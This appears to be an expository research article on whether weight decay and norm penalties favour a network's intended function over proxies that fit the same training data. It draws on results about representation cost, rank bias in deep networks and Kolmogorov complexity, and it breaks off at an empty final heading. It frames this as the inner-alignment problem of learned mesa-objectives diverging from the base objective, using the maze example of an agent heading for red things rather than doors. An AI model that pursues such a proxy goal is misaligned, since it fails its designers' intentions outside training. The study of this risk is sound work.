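# Whether intended objectives have lower weight norm than proxy objectives

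## Two functions that fit the same data

The weight norm of a neural network is the sum of the squares of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Many training methods keep this sum small while they fit the network to examples. Many different functions usually fit the examples equally well, so the pressure toward small weights can determine which one the network learns. This matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The pressure helps if the intended function needs smaller weights than the others that fit the examples, and does harm if it needs larger ones.

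### What the training data leave open

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, often the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Units in one layer feed units in the next, and the last layer gives the output. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples.

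The loss depends only on the training examples, so two networks that give the same outputs on them have the same loss, whatever they do elsewhere. Network size does not narrow the choice much either. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* that practical networks are often large enough to fit any labels on the training data. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. Testing the models on held-out examples, which are kept out of training, may not reveal their differences. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently under stress tests.

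*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a door or for a red object.

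The intended function is the one the designer wants on all inputs, not just those in training. A proxy is a different function that matches the intended one on most or all training examples but differs from it elsewhere. A proxy is exact if it matches on every training example, as heading for red things does, and approximate if some training examples contradict it. Waterbirds, one of the datasets used in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), contains an approximate proxy. It is a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A classifier that uses only the background gets the other 5% wrong, so a network that relies on the background has to memorize those photographs as exceptions. The machine-learning literature calls a feature like the background a shortcut. Lim and colleagues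 write that networks that learn shortcuts can reach minimum training loss and still fail outside the training set.

### Where the question arose

Hubinger's maze belongs to a discussion of trained networks that themselves search through possible plans for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion used in training the base objective, and the criterion such a network uses in its own search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed well in the training environment. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the two objectives, while outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend.

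If the training mazes don't distinguish pursuing doors from pursuing red things, something other than the data must determine which one the agent pursues. Hubinger and colleagues list a penalty on a network's parameters as one source of bias toward simple solutions, and designers can set this penalty. If intended behaviour reliably required a lower weight norm than its proxies, designers could use an ordinary norm penalty to favour it when the training data fit both.

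The costs defined below apply to functions from inputs to outputs. A goal is what a system's internal decision-making aims at, so ranking functions by cost does not by itself rank goals.

### What weight decay does

Weight decay is a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. It began as an extra term in the loss, as Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, recounts. Instead of lowering the loss L alone, training lowers

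L + λ‖W‖²/2,

where ‖W‖² is the weight norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the extra term with respect to any weight is λ times that weight. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore becomes

new W = (1 − ηλ) W − η × (slope of L).

Each step multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one and then makes the usual correction for the loss.

Apte works out a case with a single weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − c)², which is lowest at w = c. With weight decay of strength λ, w settles at ac/(a + λ). With c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the weight ends near 0.91 if the loss is steep (a = 1) and near 0.09 if it is nearly flat (a = 0.01). Weight decay therefore most affects the aspects of a network that the data barely constrain, which is why it bears on the choice between an intended function and a proxy.

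Shrinkage matches the penalty exactly under plain gradient descent, but less closely under the optimizers that engineers now use on large models. AdamW divides each weight's correction by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, but applies the shrinkage outside that division, so the shrinkage is no longer equivalent to adding a term to the loss. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that if AdamW converges when training on all the data at every step, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for minimizing the loss with no single weight larger than 1/λ in size. Muon, which has become more widely used since 2025, involves a different norm. According to *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), weight decay with Muon keeps the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the most it can stretch any vector, to at most 1/λ.

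The purpose of weight decay has also changed. Apte argues that when training examples far outnumber weights, overfitting is unlikely and weight decay mainly helps stabilize training and reach a lower final loss. Results about the sum of squared weights therefore describe an idealized training rule, and how far they apply to any particular large model is an open question.

### From the cost of weights to the cost of a function

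Weight norm is a property of a particular setting of the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, illustrate this with a single ReLU unit that computes v · max(0, wx). Dividing v by any positive number and multiplying w by the same number leaves the output unchanged. With v = 4 and w = 1, the weight norm is 17. The same function has a norm of 8 with v = 2 and w = 2, and about 160,000 with v = 400 and w = 0.01. To give this function a single weight norm, one must therefore specify which setting to use.

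The natural choice is the smallest weight norm with which a given architecture can compute the function f. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, call this the representation cost of f, written R(f). For the single unit above, it is 8. The number depends on the architecture and on some conventions. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, halve the sum of squares, which only rescales the cost. They also leave out the bias terms, the constants that units add to their sums, and note that penalizing these would substantially change the results.

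Representation cost turns a statement about weights into one about functions. Write θ for all the weights together and f_θ for the function they compute. Any search for the best θ can proceed in two stages: for each function, find the cheapest weights that compute it, and then choose among the functions. The loss depends on the weights only through the function, so it stays constant during the first stage and only the norm varies. This gives

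min over θ of [L(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖²] = min over θ and f, with f_θ = f, of [L(f) + λ‖θ‖²] = min over f of [L(f) + λR(f)].

Savarese and colleagues state the equivalence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Jacot (2023) states it for deeper ones in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*. Ongie and Parhi extend it to other models and penalties.

Suppose the intended function and a proxy have the same training loss. The loss cancels, and their totals differ by λ times R(intended) − R(proxy), so the function with the smaller R has the lower total. If the proxy is approximate, its R must include the memorized exceptions, because the proxy only matches the intended function's loss with them. The effect remains even when λ is very small. Where a best fit exists, *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) shows that as the penalty goes to zero, the minimizers approach the smallest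 weights that achieve the best fit, so in that limit the penalty only breaks ties between equally good fits.

The equivalence concerns the lowest achievable total and doesn't establish that training reaches it. Jacot defines R(f) relative to a set of inputs. If that set contains only the training inputs, an intended function and its exact proxy are the same function on it, so they have the same R(f). Their values can differ only if the set includes inputs on which the two functions disagree.

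### A worked example with two features

For a classifier, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the score f(x) be the classifier's answer. The margin on an example is y · f(x), which measures how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier halves every margin and cuts the squared norm to a quarter, but changes none of its answers. Norms are therefore comparable only at equal margin, and the usual convention is to require a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The minimum-norm solution is the setting of the weights with the smallest norm that meets this requirement. In the linear case it is commonly called the max-margin solution, as in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

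Suppose each input has two features. In every training example, the intended feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the proxy feature equals 2y, so the two features always have the same sign. A linear classifier with weight w₁ on the intended feature and w₂ on the proxy has margin w₁ + 2w₂ on every training example. Because it has only one weight per feature, its representation cost is w₁² + w₂².

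| Classifier | Weights (intended, proxy) | Squared norm | Score at (1, 2), as in training | Score at (1, −2), features in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy feature only | (0, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| Minimum-norm solution | (1/5, 2/5) | 1/5 | 1 | −3/5 |

The weights with margin exactly 1 form a line. The shortest vector from the origin to that line points in the direction (1, 2), which gives the weights 1/5 and 2/5 in the last row.

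Using the proxy alone takes a quarter of the squared weight norm that using the intended feature takes, only because the proxy's values are twice as large. If the proxy has values ±B, the squared norm for using it alone is 1/B². The two features tie at B = 1. At B = 1/2, the squared norm is 4 for the proxy and 1 for the intended feature. Recording the proxy in units four times as large would turn ±2 into ±1/2 and reverse the ranking without changing any information in the data. Puli and colleagues include a similar factor B in their linear model of shortcut learning, and give the same intuition for why using the shortcut can take a lower norm.

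Scale also matters in networks much more complex than this toy example. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label. The network tended to rely on the colour of the shape that covered more pixels, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. When both features were noisy, they found little such bias in linear models, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. The linear result is consistent with the table because, when classes are noisy and overlap, the loss alone determines the best linear classifier, and doubling a feature just halves its weight. In the two-feature example, the loss does not determine which classifier is chosen, so the norm does.

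The function with the lowest norm in the table uses both features and is neither of the candidates. Four-fifths of its score comes from the proxy, and its output matches the proxy when the two features conflict. The blend also depends on which norm is used. A bound on the largest single weight, like the one Xie and Li derive for AdamW, would give each feature a weight of 1/3 at margin 1, and the score in the conflict case would be −1/3.

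So the intended function needs a lower norm than every other function that fits the data, not just the proxy someone has thought of. When B = 1/2, as before, the intended feature alone gives a squared norm of 1 and the proxy alone gives 4. But the minimum-norm solution is still a mixture, with weights 4/5 and 2/5 and a squared norm of 4/5. On an input of (1, −1/2), the mixture scores 3/5 and gives the intended answer. If the proxy feature is −3 instead, the score falls to −2/5 and the answer flips.

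## Which functions need small weights in shallow and very deep networks

An exact formula for the representation cost of ReLU networks exists in only a few cases. The simplest is a network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of unlimited size.

### The cost of a bend

Each unit in such a network contributes a term v · max(0, wx + b). Its graph is flat on one side of the point where wx + b = 0 and has slope vw on the other, so it bends once, and the slope changes there by |vw|. Savarese and colleagues proved that the representation cost of a function f on the whole line is

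R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral adds up all the changes in the graph's slope, whether the graph bends upward or downward. The other quantity is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and the far right. R(f) is half the weight norm, which does not include biases.

The sum of (v² + w²)/2 over all units cannot be lower, because each term is at least |vw|, with equality when v and w have the same size. The units' bends must produce all the bends of f, so the values of |vw| add up to at least the total change of slope. Each unit also has slope vw at one end of the line and slope 0 at the other, so the same values add up to at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. Savarese and colleagues showed that networks can reach the larger of these two bounds or get arbitrarily close to it.

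Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the right output always equals the input. The designer may want y = x to hold for negative inputs too, or may want the absolute value, y = |x|. A third function fits the data just as well but outputs 0 for every negative input.

| Function | Total change of slope | Sum of end slopes | R(f) | R(f) with a free linear connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
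| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x if positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third function is a single ReLU unit. The other two each need a pair of units, one for each side of zero, and so have twice the norm penalty. If a designer intended either of those two, minimising the norm would favour a different function.

The formula gives at least 1 for every function that fits these data. The average slope between 0 and 10 is 1, so if the end slopes are p and q, the total change of slope is at least |1 − p| + |1 − q|. The total change of slope and |p + q| therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one of these two quantities in the formula must be at least 1.

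Other functions tie with the third one. With free biases, a bend adds the same amount to the norm wherever it sits, so a function that follows y = x down to −1,000 and stays constant below that also has a norm of 1. If a designer meant y = x and expects no input below −1,000, the intended behaviour therefore has as low a norm as any other, and minimising the norm does not single it out. The bend in the absolute value cannot be moved in this way, because the slope has to change from −1 to 1 at zero. Ties are common in this setting. Savarese and colleagues fitted networks of 20 and 100 units to the same ten points with a small penalty, and the two networks computed different functions with the same minimal norm of 4.35.

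Penalizing the biases breaks many of these ties. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved that this multiplies the norm needed for a bend at position x by √(1 + x²), with a further correction for the linear part of the function. The three functions in the table keep their norms of 2, 2 and 1, because units that bend at zero need no bias. The bend at −1,000 now needs a norm of about 1,000. Any function that rises by 10 between x = −5 and x = 5, as y = x does, needs a norm of at least 10/√26, or about 1.96, because a unit of norm 1 can change its output by at most √26 between those points. The function that outputs 0 for negative inputs still needs a norm of only 1.

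The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a direct linear connection from input to output that the penalty ignores. Ongie and colleagues use such a connection to simplify their formulas, as do Boursier and Flammarion. The penalty then applies only to bends. This reverses the ranking for the intended function y = x, which now has zero penalty, less than both alternatives. The absolute value, also an intended function, still has the highest penalty of the three.

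### More inputs and a second hidden layer

Ongie and colleagues extended the formula to any number of inputs, for networks with the free linear connection. Their version uses the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans. For each direction in input space, the transform gives the function's total over every slice perpendicular to that direction. The weight norm needed to represent the function is roughly the size of a high-order derivative of these totals, added up over all directions and positions.

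In a network with one hidden layer, a function that varies along only one direction needs the same weight norm as the corresponding function of a single variable. Functions confined to a small region need more, and the norm required for a smooth bump of fixed height grows in proportion to 1/ε as its radius ε shrinks. The required norm is infinite for a pyramid over the plane, which rises to a point and is zero outside a bounded region, because no network with one hidden layer can approximate it arbitrarily well on the whole plane with bounded weights, however many units it has. A network with two hidden layers can compute the pyramid exactly with a small norm. In a shallow network, a proxy that depends on a single direction could therefore need a far smaller norm than an intended function that responds only to a particular combination of inputs, and a second hidden layer could remove much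 of the difference.

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect also holds when the network only has to approximate the function over a bounded space. For a certain family of functions of 2d inputs, two hidden layers can do this with a norm that grows only polynomially in d, while with one hidden layer even a rough approximation requires a norm that grows faster than exponentially. The paper also proves that some functions take an exponential number of examples to learn with a norm penalty and one hidden layer but only a polynomial number with two, and that the reverse never happens.

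They also warn against comparing the raw weight norms that one function needs at two depths, because the result depends on how one adds up the norms of the layers. Comparing an intended function with a proxy avoids this problem as long as both norms are for the same architecture.

### What depth does to a linear network

The effect of depth is easiest to see in deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs. Such a network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix A. The singular values of A are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions, and the rank of A is the number of nonzero singular values.

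An L-layer network can stretch by a factor s with the smallest weight norm by stretching by s^(1/L) in each layer, which adds L · s^(2/L) to the norm. The smallest weight norm for A, divided by L, is therefore the sum of s^(2/L) over A's singular values. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero s, so the sum approaches the rank of A and the size of the stretches matters less and less.

Suppose one matrix stretches one direction by 10 and flattens all others, while a second keeps two directions at their original length and flattens the rest. With two layers, the minimum squared weight norm per layer is 10 for the first matrix and 2 for the second. With six layers the values are 2.15 and 2, and with seven they are 1.93 and 2. The first matrix, which has rank 1, therefore needs a smaller weight norm than the second at seven or more layers.

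Depth also changes how large the weights must be to represent an average of two functions. Suppose one function copies the first of two inputs to the first of two outputs, and another copies the second input to the second output. In a linear network of any depth, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for each function is 1 per layer. Their average has two singular values of 1/2, and its smallest sum per layer is 1 with two layers, 1.26 with three and 1.74 with ten. Ongie and Parhi proved that in deep ReLU networks with at least three layers of weights, two inputs and two outputs, the average of some pairs of functions also needs a larger weight norm than either function. Small weights favoured a blend of the intended feature and the proxy in the linear classifier with two features, but they need not do so in deep networks with several outputs.

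### Rank for nonlinear functions

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, found a similar limit for deep ReLU networks. The result uses two definitions that extend rank to continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces.

The Jacobian of a function at a given input is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input variable. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can move when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian rank of the function is the largest value of this rank over all inputs where the slopes exist. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number k such that the function splits into two continuous piecewise linear steps, where the first computes k intermediate variables from the input and the second computes the outputs from those variables alone.

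Jacot proved that, on a bounded set of inputs,

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f)/L as L grows ≤ bottleneck rank.

The upper bound comes from an explicit construction. The first few layers compute the k intermediate variables, the last few compute the outputs, and all the layers between copy the k variables. Copying one variable takes a single weight of 1, so each middle layer adds k to the norm. The first and last parts add a fixed amount, which becomes negligible per layer in a very deep network. For the lower bound, at every depth L and any input where f is differentiable, the sum of s^(2/L) over the singular values s of the Jacobian is at most R(f)/L.

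The two ranks usually agree, but not always. A function that copies points on a circle has Jacobian rank 1, because a point on a circle can move in only one direction at a time. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because any single number that records the position, such as an angle, has to jump somewhere on the circle, which a continuous function cannot do. Jacot conjectured that the limiting cost always equals the bottleneck rank, and as of 2026 Ongie and Parhi still describe this as a conjecture. They show that the bounds hold whether or not the penalty includes biases, and they extend the lower bound to functions that networks can only approximate. The matching upper bound for those functions remains open.

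### How a rank-1 proxy becomes cheaper

The limit suggests a general argument that proxies have lower weight norm than intended functions. For any finite training set, there is a direction in input space along which no two training inputs share a position. A proxy can compute an input's position along that direction, then linearly interpolate between the correct outputs for the training inputs on either side. This function fits every training example through a single variable, so its bottleneck rank is 1. It memorizes the examples, and its outputs between them depend on an arbitrary ordering of the inputs.

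A linear function of too low a rank generally cannot fit the data, but a nonlinear network can always fit it with a rank-1 function. Jacot showed that this fit needs a squared weight norm of at most 1 + C_N/L per layer, where C_N depends on the training set. An intended function with bottleneck rank k needs at most k + C/L per layer, where C depends only on that function. However large C_N is, C_N/L becomes negligible in a deep enough network, so the fit with the smallest norm has a rank of approximately 1, even if the intended function has a Jacobian rank of 2 or more.

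Suppose the per-layer upper bound is 2 + 20/L for an intended function of rank 2 and 1 + 220/L for a rank-1 proxy. With 50 layers the bounds are 2.4 and 5.4. They meet at 2.1 when L = 200, and with 400 layers they are 2.05 and 1.55. Because these are only upper bounds, the crossing does not show at what depth the proxy starts to have the smaller norm. But if the intended function stretches two independent directions by a factor of at least 1 at some input, its lower bound is 2 per layer at every depth, so the proxy certainly has the smaller norm beyond 220 layers. Below that depth, these bounds don't determine which norm is smaller.

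Other work finds the same pressure in the weights themselves. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that when a small network can fit the data, the weight matrices of the minimum-norm solution in a much deeper network are on average close to rank 1, regardless of width. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) uses a simplified model to compare two ways a deep classifier can arrange its classes internally. In neural collapse, each class shrinks to a single point and all classes are equally far apart. A less symmetrical arrangement achieves a lower regularized loss because its intermediate layers have a rank of only about √K for K classes.

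Low rank can also visibly change a classifier's answers. If a classifier reduces its input to one variable, its classes occupy stretches of a line, and at most two can meet at any point. Jacot trained networks to separate four S-shaped groups of points in a plane. Three classes met in some places when the networks had two layers, but not when they had nine.

### When more data restores the intended rank

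Jacot's answer to the rank-1 argument is that memorizing becomes expensive as the training set grows. Suppose the intended outputs fill a k-dimensional region, with k at least 2. The rank-1 function has to visit all N training outputs along a single path, and the shortest path through N random points in such a region has a length proportional to N^(1−1/k). The inputs span only a bounded distance, so the function must change very steeply somewhere, and steep slopes require large weights. With high probability, the cost per layer of any rank-1 fit exceeds

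c · N^((2/L)(1−1/k)),

where c does not depend on N. The bound for the intended function, k + C/L, does not grow with N at all. With enough data the intended function is cheaper than every rank-1 fit.

The amount of data that guarantees this rises very quickly with depth. For k = 2 the condition is N > ((2 + C/L)/c)^L. If C is 20, as in the illustration, and c is 1, the condition requires about a million examples for ten layers and about six trillion for thirty. It is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller training sets may be enough. For a given amount of data, Jacot expects a middle range of depths in which the minimum-norm solution has the right rank. Shallower networks may use too many intermediate variables and deeper ones too few, and the range widens as the amount of data grows. The guarantee rules out only rank 1, so when the intended rank is 5, it does not exclude a proxy of rank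 2, 3 or 4.

In experiments, networks found the right rank more readily than the guarantee suggests. Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples generated from a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, and the activity in its middle layers was approximately four-dimensional. In later experiments, on data with an optimal rank of 2, Jacot varied the depth and found that deeper networks settled on lower ranks. For each rank, the weight norm rose almost linearly with depth, with a slope equal to the rank, as the theory predicts. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and the weights went to zero.

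Neither set of experiments produced a network that fitted the data with too low a rank, although the theory shows that such solutions exist and, at sufficient depth, have the smallest norm. This may be because they are very narrow minima, which ordinary training steps tend to jump out of. The path of training may matter too. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), the first direction in which a deep ReLU network escapes its initial plateau has bottleneck rank 1, and the paper conjectures that the rank then rises gradually.

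A preference for low rank can also favour the intended function. A function that ignores irrelevant differences between inputs needs fewer intermediate variables, so Jacot interprets this preference as a tendency to learn symmetries. One experiment tested this with a 25-layer network that had to predict how a simulated training run would unfold from its starting point. The right answer depended on only two properties of that point and didn't change when the point was rotated around a certain axis. The network learned a two-dimensional internal representation, and represented starting points almost identically if they differed only by such a rotation. On this interpretation, a network whose rank is too low has learned a spurious symmetry and treats inputs alike when the designer wants different answers.

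### Networks with skip connections

The construction behind the upper bound relies on the weight norm needed to copy variables from layer to layer. Most large modern networks are residual, meaning each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Copying then needs no weight norm, since a block with all its weights at zero passes its input through unchanged.

*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) showed that a preference for low rank can persist. In addition to their blocks, residual networks have an input matrix and an output matrix. When the penalty applies mainly to those two matrices, the network with the lowest penalty keeps them small and uses the blocks to amplify the signal. Each variable that needs amplifying increases the penalty.

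Let ρ be the strength of the penalty on the blocks relative to the penalty on the two outer matrices. For linear networks with infinitely many blocks of two matrices each, a singular value s adds s to the total penalty if it is at most ρ, and ρ(1 + log(s/ρ)) if it is larger. When ρ is large, the total is the sum of the singular values, and when ρ is close to zero, the total is nearly proportional to the rank. Ordinary weight decay applies the same strength to every weight, so ρ = 1. The matrix with one nonzero singular value of 10 then has a penalty of 3.30, and the matrix with two nonzero singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2, so the higher-rank matrix has the smaller penalty even at infinite depth. At ρ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.56 and 0.66, so the lower-rank matrix has the smaller penalty.

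For nonlinear residual networks, Boix-Adsera proved bounds in terms of the same two ranks, but only in the limit where ρ goes to zero. The argument that very deep networks favour low-rank proxies therefore applies to residual networks only under some settings of the penalty.

### Where rank does not separate the candidates

The memorizing function of rank 1 needs to agree with the intended function only at the training inputs, but many proxies agree with the intended function over whole regions. For example, heading for red things matches heading for doors in every maze with red doors, including new mazes with slightly different layouts and shades of red. Functions that agree throughout a region have the same Jacobian there, and a function's Jacobian rank is the highest rank its Jacobian reaches at any input. So if the intended function reaches its full Jacobian rank within the region, the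 proxy's Jacobian rank is at least as high. If the intended function's bottleneck rank also equals its Jacobian rank, the proxy cannot have a lower weight norm per layer in the limit of great depth.

Rank also cannot separate functions with a single output, such as a classifier's score or a model that rates answers with one number. The output itself can serve as the only intermediate variable, so the bottleneck rank is at most 1, even for a function that takes a very large circuit to compute. Every non-constant function of this kind also has a Jacobian rank of 1. The intended function and the proxy therefore both need a weight norm of about 1 per layer in a very deep network. More data does not help separate them, because the exponent in Jacot's bound on memorizing functions is zero for k = 1.

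Smaller terms in the cost then decide. In the 2023 paper, Jacot expanded the cost of a function in a network with L layers as

R(f) = L · R₀(f) + R₁(f) + R₂(f)/L + …

R₀ is the limiting rank, and R₁ measures how irregular the function is. At any input where the Jacobian has rank R₀, R₁ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values. For a function with one output, that product is the function's steepness at that input. Making the function ten times as steep raises this lower bound by 2 log 10, or about 4.6, regardless of the network's depth.

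The linear example with two features shows how large such a term can be. With one layer, the squared norm is 1 for the intended feature alone and 1/4 for the proxy alone. In a linear network with ten layers, the values are 10 and 8.71, and with a hundred layers, 100 and 98.62. The relative advantage of the proxy almost vanishes, but the absolute difference approaches 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The pressure toward the proxy therefore persists as layers are added if the strength of the penalty stays fixed, but fades if the designer divides the strength by the number of layers, as Jacot did in the 2022 analysis.

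R₁ has no general formula for nonlinear functions. Jacot proved lower bounds and some rules for sums and compositions, which show that steep functions have high R₁ but do not give its exact value for a given function. Two functions with the same rank and similar steepness may still differ in R₁, and the known bounds do not determine which has the lower value.

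## Weight norm as a measure of program length

Rank and steepness describe how a function's outputs vary, but two functions that match on both can need very different amounts of computation. Two recent theorems connect the size of a network's weights to the amount of computation, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit in one theorem and by the length of a computer program in the other.

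### Circuits and programs

A Boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, each of which turns one or two bits into a single bit. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. If the inputs and outputs are real numbers, the circuit works on their binary digits, and its size depends on the acceptable error ε.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f in some fixed programming language, however long that program takes to run. A program can repeat its instructions in a loop, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for every step. For example, a circuit needs at least 999,999 gates to check whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones, because the answer depends on every bit and each gate combines at most two signals. A program of a few lines can do the same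 for any number of bits.

A function can therefore have a low K(f) but a huge circuit if a short program computes it by a very long search. K(f) and circuit size may rank an intended function and a proxy in opposite orders.

### Circuit size and the weights of a residual network

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to a measure of the weights in residual networks, or ResNets. A simplified version of the measure multiplies the size of each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight, then adds up the products:

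S = sum over all weights θᵢ of |θᵢ| × (typical size of ∂f/∂θᵢ).

The weight norm squares the weights, but S does not, and S also depends on how each weight affects the output. A weight with no effect on the output adds to the weight norm but not to S, so a theorem about S does not directly apply to networks trained with weight decay.

If S is small, a network can lose most of its weights with little change in its output. Jacot argues this by deleting weights at random, mostly those with small products, and enlarging the rest to compensate. About S²/ε² weights are enough to keep the error near ε, however many the network had at first. With S = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 weights. Each remaining weight needs only a modest number of gates for its arithmetic, so the function has a circuit of roughly S²/ε² gates.

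That calculation ignores interactions between the deleted weights. The full proof uses a larger measure, which multiplies each weight by the size of the signals that reach it and by the largest factor by which later layers can amplify its effect.

The bound in the other direction comes from turning a circuit into a network. Bits become +1 and −1, AND becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR the maximum, and NOT a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each operation. A minimum or maximum passes on one of its inputs unchanged, so a small disturbance inside the network never grows on its way to an output. Each gate therefore adds a bounded amount to the measure, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of gates, or somewhat more if the circuit has many layers. For real-valued inputs, the network finds the nearest points on a grid, runs the circuit on each of them and interpolates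 between the results.

Interpolation works only if the function does not jump, so both bounds also depend on how abruptly the function changes. A rule with a sharp threshold may need only a few gates, but a ResNet computes a continuous function and cannot closely approximate a jump. A smooth proxy could therefore have a lower measure than an intended function with a sharp threshold, even if the intended function has the smaller circuit.

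Because the two bounds do not match, translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. Jacot suspects that this happens only when the best circuits for different levels of error have little in common. The guarantee is better for functions built up from smooth steps. If each step has 12 inputs and can be differentiated twice, the number of gates in the best circuits grows like ε⁻⁶ as the permitted error ε shrinks. The guarantee for the ResNet measure is then about ε^(−7.5), compared with ε⁻¹² under squaring.

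### Program length and the weights of a looped transformer

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a result about the weight norm itself for looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly. In Musat's version, the working memory also grows by one position at every step, so the network can run any program for as many steps as necessary.

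Each weight is a multiple of some small number δ, up to a fixed maximum size. A nonzero weight therefore adds at least δ² to the norm and can hold only a limited number of bits. Without this restriction, a single weight could store an unlimited amount of information in its decimal places.

The theorem states that, as K(f) grows,

R(f)/δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where R(f) is the smallest weight norm that computes f exactly on every input, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The left side is the norm counted in weights of the smallest nonzero size. Similar formulas hold for the sum of absolute weights and for higher powers.

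One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has n nonzero weights. Units that receive no nonzero weights do nothing, so the program can omit them, leaving at most about n units. The program lists the nonzero weights, using log₂ n bits for the unit each weight comes from and, on average, a bounded number of further bits for where it leads and its value. A fixed piece of code then simulates the network from this list, so the whole program has about n log₂ n bits, plus a term proportional to n. No program for f can be shorter than K(f), so n must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

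The other half shows how to store a program in a network. The positions of the nonzero weights, rather than their values, encode the program. A 4-by-4 matrix with three nonzero entries, all equal to δ, has 560 possible patterns, enough to store nine bits, or three per nonzero weight. In larger matrices, each nonzero weight has more possible positions and so stores more bits. Musat adds a small reading circuit that steps through the matrix one entry at a time and copies the program into working memory. A fixed set of weights then acts as a general-purpose computer and runs the program. As the program gets longer, the reading circuit grows more slowly than the matrix and the computer stays the same size, so for long enough programs almost all of the norm comes from the matrix.

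Unlike the very deep networks in the rank results, a looped transformer reuses its weights, so running for longer adds nothing to the norm.

### From lower norm to shorter program

Where these theorems apply and the gap between two functions is large enough, the function with the lower norm has the shorter program. Alignment writers usually argue in terms of program length, asking whether the behaviour people want is simpler to specify than its proxies. Bushnaq (2025) notes in *From SLT to AIT* that much work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, builds on algorithmic information theory, whose central quantity is Kolmogorov complexity.

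In the maze example, the programs for heading to doors and heading to red things can share all their code for vision and planning, and differ in the test that picks out the target. A test for red needs only a comparison of colour values. A test for doors of any colour probably needs more code, which would make the program for the proxy, heading to red things, the shorter one, unless the program already recognizes doors for some other purpose.

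Pure memorization of a large training set takes a long program, though. In sufficiently deep ordinary networks, the rank-1 function that interpolates between training examples has the lowest norm, but its program must contain every answer that doesn't follow from a pattern.

A low norm also gives some assurance that a network will do well on new examples. Musat shows that if a network fits all its training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most roughly the length of its description in bits divided by the number of training examples. This gives no assurance that the network has learned the intended function rather than a proxy that agrees with it on everything from that source, because such a proxy satisfies the same bound.

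### Differences too small to resolve

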